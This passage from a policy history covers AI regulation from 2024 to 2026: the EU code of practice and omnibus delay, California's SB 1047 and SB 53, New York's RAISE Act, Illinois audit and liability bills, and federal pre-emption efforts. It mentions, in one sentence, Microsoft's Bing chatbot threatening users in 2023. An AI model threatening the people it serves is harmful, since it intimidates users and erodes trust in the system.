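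Other critics objected to industry's influence on the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had complained that April that model providers got their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommending the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Even if developers did shape the code in their favor, it did not satisfy Meta or xAI.

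### The appeals for delay and the digital omnibus

In the summer of 2025, a group of European companies including Mistral asked the EU to delay parts of its AI rules for two years, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Catenaa's *Meta Won't Sign EU AI Agreement Due To Add Of Uncertainities* (2025) also names Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Most of these companies are customers of the frontier developers rather than rivals, and they worried about the rules on high-risk uses at least as much as the rules on models.

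That November the Commission changed its mind about the high-risk rules and proposed a "digital omnibus", a single bill amending several provisions. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The bill took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

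The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in AI and gave providers of existing image and text generators four more months to start marking their output. It tightened the law in other respects, adding the ban on fake nudes and widening the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The companies that had asked for more time therefore got much of what they wanted, but the omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the frontier developers' main obligations.

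Lobbying is one explanation for the delay, and late technical standards are another. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties by following these standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026. Industry bears some responsibility for the lateness, since Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee writing the standards, but nobody has shown that they delayed the work on purpose. The delay also fitted a wider policy of simplifying EU rules. EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026) lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. This policy is an alternative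 to AI lobbying as an explanation for the delay, but business lobbying helped to create it too.

### Does the Act hold Europe back?

The industry's best argument is about uncertainty more than strictness. If a rule takes effect before its standard is written, a company must either guess what the standard will require, and perhaps redo the work, or keep its product off the market. Large companies can hire lawyers to interpret the rule, and studies of EU privacy law suggest that such costs weigh more on small ones. The European Union conceded in the omnibus that the burden had been "heavier than expected". Some scholars with no commercial stake go further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gained time.

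It is harder to show that the Act explains Europe's weakness in frontier AI. American companies were well ahead before the Act existed, and its duties for high-risk systems have yet to apply. Expected rules can still deter investors, but so can scarce capital, costly electricity and a market divided among 27 countries.

In November 2025, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital laws, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights. Their objection to delay is stronger than the dates alone suggest, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep screening applicants well after December 2027 with software that nobody had checked against the Act. The late standards were a reason to give companies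 more time, but not to exempt products sold during that time from the rules afterwards.

The dispute over models has moved from drafting to enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In October, incidents at AI laboratories became the rules' first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, about safety incidents, and civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

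## State laws on frontier AI, from California's SB 1047 to New York's RAISE Act

Congress passed no law on frontier models while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, so state legislators began to write their own. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, made the first serious attempt in February 2024 with California's SB 1047. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. Some of them had spent a year asking for oversight in general terms, and they now had to decide whether to support or oppose a specific bill of more than twenty pages.

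### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The largest models known in the summer of 2024 were trained with fewer operations than that. A fine-tuned model, made by training an existing model further, was covered only if the existing model was covered and the additional training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

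Before training a model, the developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the company would test for "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own. The company would have to publish the protocol, with trade secrets blacked out. It would also have to assess the finished model before release, and could not release one that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check the company's compliance every year. The company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

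SB 1047 was weaker than the licence Altman had requested in 2023, because no official had to approve a release. The company decided for itself whether to release a model, and an attorney general who disagreed could ask a court to stop it. The main fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million. To decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol and compare it with those of its rivals.

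### The opponents

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that states would compete with Washington for scarce experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. He thought states could usefully legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law, and told CalMatters (2024) that he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted.

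OpenAI's argument is consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported, which would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law, given researchers access to computing, and funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to make a model safer in the meantime, which weakens the argument. SB 1047 also contained a clause giving federal law precedence, so passing it would not have prevented Congress from taking over.

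Meta objected to the bill's substance in a June letter, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The company complained that the bill required developers to meet testing standards that did not yet exist and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The complaint about open source was partly right about the final text. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall a Llama model from everyone who had downloaded it. But the duty to take reasonable care also covered copies that other people had altered cheaply, for instance by removing the safeguards, which Meta could not prevent after release. Wiener's supporters could answer that this was a reason to be careful before publishing the weights of such a dangerous model.

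Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, campaigned hardest against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also sent Wiener a long legal letter, arguing mainly that the bill would cover start-ups. Two of the supporting arguments are poor. The firm pointed out that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train their models, but the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. It also said that three existing models exceeded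 the fine-tuning threshold, but it counted the computation used for each model's entire training, while the bill counted only the computation used for fine-tuning.

The letter's other objections were stronger. Auditors had no agreed standards to apply. Start-ups that built on a covered model could have suddenly lost access to it if the attorney general forced the developer to shut it down. Executives would have had to describe uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and competitors might have obtained confidential safety documents through public records requests. Legislators dropped the criminal penalty later that month, and the final bill exempted the protocols and audit reports from public records law.

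Elon Musk, who owned xAI, disagreed and said California should probably pass SB 1047. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on 26 August in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. Musk was then suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so he may have welcomed rules for his rival. But the same rules would have applied to xAI once it trained a large enough model, and he had been calling for AI regulation for years before he founded the company.

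### What Anthropic's amendments removed

Anthropic did not support the bill at first. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would do so only if legislators made a long list of changes. It mainly asked them to replace enforcement before any harm with deterrence. The July text let the state sue for large penalties if it judged a company's precautions inadequate, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy, yet still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

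Anthropic wanted each company to write and publish whatever protocol it thought best. Under its proposal, the state could punish a company for having no protocol, for breaking or lying about the one it had, or for creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would weigh the protocol's quality in deciding whether the company was liable.

In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee accepted many of these requests. Its amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have issued safety guidance and accredited auditors. They also removed the criminal penalties for perjury and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm. The final text also omitted a section that would have required uniform pricing for computing and AI models. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, Wiener acknowledged that many of the changes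 addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause and the new agency.

The committee did not grant other requests. Anthropic had wanted fifteen days to report an incident, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. Data-centre operators still had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and whistleblower protections still extended to contractors. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about the whistleblower protections, whereas Anthropic had asked legislators to narrow them, fearing that disgruntled workers would leak trade secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered the protections one of the bill's strengths. He believed they would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which, he said, Microsoft released an early OpenAI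 model to a few thousand users in India without approval.

The most important change was probably that the state could generally no longer fine a company before its model caused harm. Under the July text, a company that wrote a flimsy protocol and released a dangerous model could have owed a large penalty even if no harm followed, but under the August text the worst it faced was a court order, unless the danger was imminent. Ari Kagan, an entrepreneur who cosponsored the bill, told CalMatters that removing the agency had weakened it, though he still wanted it to pass.

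On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter of opposition, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom for Anthropic. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It thought a company like itself could manage the burden, and it valued the requirement that developers be honest about their safety practices, because nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It remained uneasy about the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) noted that the letter stopped short of endorsing the bill.

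Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 are consistent with wanting a law with light requirements. If the company had wanted to defeat the bill, it would have had no reason to tell the governor, while he was still undecided, that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Critics can still fairly say that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to get a weaker bill and then declined to back it outright.

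### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 at the end of August. Newsom was under pressure from his own party to reject it. Eight House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, signed a joint letter against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "more harmful than helpful" in a separate statement. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

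The first two objections imply different laws. If small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more developers, which is the opposite of what most of the bill's opponents wanted. If the danger depends only on the setting in which a model is used, a law should regulate uses rather than models, but then it wouldn't apply to a model that could help design a weapon until somebody used it that way.

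Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies opposing it wanted, but he did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He asked a group of experts to advise on another state law, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

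### Can a safety rule come too early?

In June 2026 Amodei explained his mixed feelings about SB 1047 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not which dangers would come first or how to test for them. Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own safety policy. If a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, the ones that matter little are likely to "end up consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. Laws take much longer to rewrite than company policies. He concluded that transparency was the right rule for that period, and that by 2026 the risks were definite enough for stronger regulation.

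The 95 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and it comes from a company with an interest in the answer. The mechanism is still plausible, since compute thresholds that legislators chose before reasoning models arrived are already outdated. Anthropic had also given a rough date for its change of view, which counts in Amodei's favour. In its August 2024 letter, the company suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and Amodei called for binding tests less than two years later.

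The argument is weaker against the bill he was writing about. By late August 2024, SB 1047 contained few fixed requirements. It required a company to have a protocol and take reasonable care, but left the choice of tests and safeguards largely to the company. The July version, under which an agency would issue guidance backed by fines, was much closer to what he feared. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, but that is as much a reason to legislate early as to wait.

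In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They point out that companies produce much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A legislature that waits for proof may therefore be waiting for evidence that only the industry can supply. They also compare Lofgren's plea for more evidence with a doctor's 1965 advice to Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They note that a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy did not list the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including Li.

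The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can exploit demands for evidence, but not that such demands are wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had seen an AI model cause anything like the catastrophes SB 1047 covered.

Casper and colleagues do agree with Amodei that the first laws should make developers document and disclose risks. Anyone who asked for more evidence can be judged by whether they then supported a law to collect it. Anthropic supported one in 2025. OpenAI's record that year was weaker, as its response to California's next bill shows. Waiting also delayed mandatory outside audits, whatever anyone's motives. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, but the first state law to require them will not do so until January 2028.

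### The three laws that passed

Newsom's expert group recommended an approach built on transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. His office said it would put the developers' voluntary commitments into law. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and a maximum penalty of $10 million. The version dated 5 September, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), had narrower duties, a lower penalty and no audits.

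Three days after that amendment, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal standard. It was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). OpenAI had written to Newsom in August to suggest that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to work with the federal government's AI testing centre. This would have spared companies some duplication, but it would also have let them satisfy a state law through an agreement that California could not enforce. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

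SB 53 has two tiers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report the results of their risk assessments. The revenue threshold addresses the complaint about start-ups far more directly than SB 1047 did. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any customers could train a very capable model and escape most of the duties.

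New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill that month as too broad and said it might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, rejected the criticism. A super PAC funded by AI investors and executives later spent money to defeat him.

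Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended law.

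Illinois went further than California or New York when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass the audit by following an undemanding framework. Auditors under SB 1047 would have had a harder task, because that bill also required developers to take reasonable care.

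| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
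| Safety plan | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes, published | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Annual, from 2026 | No | No | Annual, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
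| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company positions | Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz. Qualified support: Anthropic, Musk | For: Anthropic. OpenAI sought other routes to compliance | Anthropic criticised the 2025 bill; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the amended law | For: Anthropic |

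The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full requirements, while the EU can fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The state laws will probably work mainly through publicity and the embarrassment of having to explain why a company ignored its own published plan.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to the patchwork that OpenAI warned of. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, instead calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a national standard in practice. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers, because Illinois and New York borrowed heavily from California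 and a company can follow the strictest version of each duty everywhere. That would change if more states wrote laws that departed from California's, and this risk is one of the main arguments for federal pre-emption.

### The Illinois dispute over liability

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more sharply over another Illinois bill, SB 3444, as Fortune reported in April 2026. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe, such as one that killed or seriously injured 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should come with accountability.

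A careless company can be liable under ordinary negligence law, but under this bill it would have owed victims nothing if it had published its reports. The best argument for such protection is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any developer and that no insurer would cover the whole risk. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear plants since 1957 for similar reasons, but it also makes their operators pay into a common fund for victims. Without such a fund, a limit on liability shifts the loss to the victims.

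Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill was consistent with its July 2024 letter, which proposed liability for catastrophes in place of fines before harm occurred. Anthropic opposed the bill even though it would have received the same protection as OpenAI. OpenAI's support is harder to reconcile with Altman's answer to Senator Hawley in 2023. Altman said that people could already sue the company and that he would welcome clearer laws, but the Illinois bill would have clarified the law by blocking many of those suits.

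### Sacks, Clark and the charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic's support for SB 53 brought it into conflict with the Trump administration. In an essay published in October 2025, Clark wrote that he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of where it was going. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

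Clark said he found the attack perplexing, since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei replied at greater length a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

Little evidence supports the claim that Anthropic was the main force behind the state laws. Wiener introduced SB 1047 without Anthropic's backing, the company's best-known contribution to that bill was to weaken it, and Clark had criticised the New York bill four months before Sacks's post. The claim about start-ups is no better supported, at least for the laws as passed.

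Sacks could make a better case about Anthropic's larger rivals than about start-ups. SB 53 requires companies to do roughly what Anthropic was already doing, so complying costs Anthropic little and costs competitors with thinner safety practices more. Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted its approach to become standard across the industry. But the competitors put at a disadvantage are companies such as xAI and Meta, which can afford to comply, and a safety regulator would also want a rule that makes careless companies catch up with careful ones. Sacks repeated the complaint about start-ups when Amodei made a much stronger proposal in November 2026.

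### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

That same month, Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had cosponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53. OpenAI demanded, among other things, his private messages about SB 53 with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The company had also subpoenaed other nonprofits critical of it, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate supporters of regulation.

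Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business, and that several other groups had campaigned against the restructuring at about the same time. OpenAI, he said, wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who ran a competitor. Kwon added that the company had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

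Encode had chosen to enter the case, and a company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for outside support. That explains OpenAI's questions about money, but it does much less to explain the demand for messages about a California safety bill, which had little bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Even if OpenAI did not intend to silence anyone, answering a broad subpoena takes lawyers and weeks of work, and a nonprofit with a handful of employees has to consider that before it backs the next bill.

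## The campaign to replace state AI laws with federal rules

OpenAI told California in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In March 2025 it made the same case to a receptive White House. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and invited proposals for a new AI Action Plan. In their proposals, OpenAI and Google both asked for pre-emption, in which federal law replaces state laws or stops states from making their own.

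### The submissions of March 2025

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had proposed that companies volunteer their models for federal review in return for protection from some liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the US AI Safety Institute act as the main contact. He said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

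Fortune (2025) observed that OpenAI, which had called loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, no longer wanted a federal law. Without one, the plan to release companies from state law lacked a clear legal basis, because an agency normally cannot do this unless Congress has given it that power. The plan would also have replaced duties that states could enforce with a review that companies could decline.

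Google asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws on frontier models because it considered regulating them a federal matter. It preferred common technical standards to new legal duties, and it wanted responsibility for misuse to fall mainly on whoever deployed a model. Anthropic, which did not ask for pre-emption, wanted the government to build its own capacity to test American and foreign models for dangers to national security.

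The companies differed most over export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips abroad. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, including on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China. OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's three-tier system for countries but let more of them into the top tier. Google complained that the controls disproportionately burdened American cloud companies. Each company's position suited its business, since Google, unlike Anthropic, sold computing power around the world.

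Fortune reported that Meta did not publicise its submission. Meta's best-known argument about China concerned models rather than chips. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that China could steal closed American models anyway, so keeping them closed would mainly deny them to start-ups, universities and small businesses.

### The patchwork argument

A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. If one large state requires a change in the training, people in every other state get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the requirement. If two states' requirements conflict, the developer cannot comply with both by following the stricter law. Companies also have to pay lawyers to read each new statute, even one that requires nothing new, and this expense is proportionally larger for a firm of twenty people than for Google. Aircraft are already certified federally rather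 than state by state, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) says Congress has often used pre-emption to give an industry a single standard.

In March 2025, however, the predicted patchwork of frontier safety laws did not yet exist, because no state had passed one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures, but most bills die, and many of these dealt with other subjects, such as deepfakes. The three frontier safety laws that have passed since are largely alike. Companies also already cope with fifty separate state laws on notifying people of data breaches. A patchwork could still develop, and Congress may find it easier to act before dozens of state laws have defenders.

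OpenAI also argued that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and undermining American leadership. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. OpenAI's argument is a serious one against rules that delay a release if the American lead is a matter of months, but a poor one against a transparency law, which delays very little.

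China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The checks mostly concern political content rather than catastrophic risk, but they are a form of prior approval, and DeepSeek caught up with American developers despite them.

### Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

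On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The four pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support, according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said he would welcome a single, light-touch federal approach.

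Two years earlier Altman had asked a different Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models, which is a form of prior approval. Part of the difference comes from how the senators put their questions. In 2023 Senator Kennedy had invited Altman to design his own rules, whereas Cruz described a system in terms that made it sound bad. (The EU does not in fact require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.) Someone could also want licences for the few systems approaching AGI and still oppose approval for everything else. But two months before the Cruz hearing, OpenAI's submission had also proposed voluntary review without licences, so the wording of Cruz's question can't explain the whole change.

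New evidence partly explains Altman's shift away from licensing. DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was small, and an American licence would not bind a Chinese company. Altman also told a senator that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. But the evidence of danger had grown too. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In 2023, Altman had cited a similar capability as a reason to require a licence.

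Politics and commercial interest explain more of OpenAI's change of position. In 2023 senators from both parties had welcomed the idea of an agency. By 2025 the administration was hostile to it, and OpenAI wanted the administration's help with Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Altman had announced at the White House that January. A licensing requirement would also have burdened the company more by then. GPT-4 would not have needed a licence under the 2023 proposal, but by 2025 OpenAI was preparing models that might, and its rivals were close behind.

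None of this shows that Altman was insincere in either year. A person who wants a licensing agency may reasonably stop asking for one when nobody in power will create it, but it is harder to explain why Altman would call prior approval disastrous.

### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States could not have enforced laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted criminal laws, laws that treated AI like any other technology, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. It would have suspended rules on hiring software as well as frontier models, without replacing them with federal safety rules.

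Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions affect spending or revenue, so Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Conservative groups that favour low regulation supported him. Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, promised "an end to the era of patchwork regulation" in the group's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were also urging senators to pass the moratorium.

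Amodei opposed the moratorium in an essay for The New York Times on 5 June. He accepted that the patchwork of state laws and competition with China were real concerns, but thought ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world within two. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and test results. Without a federal plan, he wrote, a moratorium would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

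Amodei wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once it existed, but he objected to removing the state laws first. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) slightly oversimplifies his view by summarising it as a defence of the states' authority to set safety standards.

Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and forty attorneys general from both parties had already written against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Cruz and other supporters joined the majority after the deal collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition.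 A second attempt later that year, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### The executive order of December 2025

According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Trump said in November 2025 that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and the next month he signed an executive order to that end. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list risked losing some broadband funding. The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress.

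An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and the constitutional route looks difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms it affected were in other states. The complaint that California is regulating AI for the whole country is similar. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal move since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

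The order did not deter the states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were regulating AI more six months later. Illinois passed its audit law during those six months. The threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funding may have discouraged legislators from proposing other bills, but nobody can count how many.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI. The standard would replace state laws that imposed undue burdens but leave states some of their authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

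### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered education and employment as well as frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal safety rules in exchange for pre-emption.

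Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan joined Obernolte because of the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire private auditors. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

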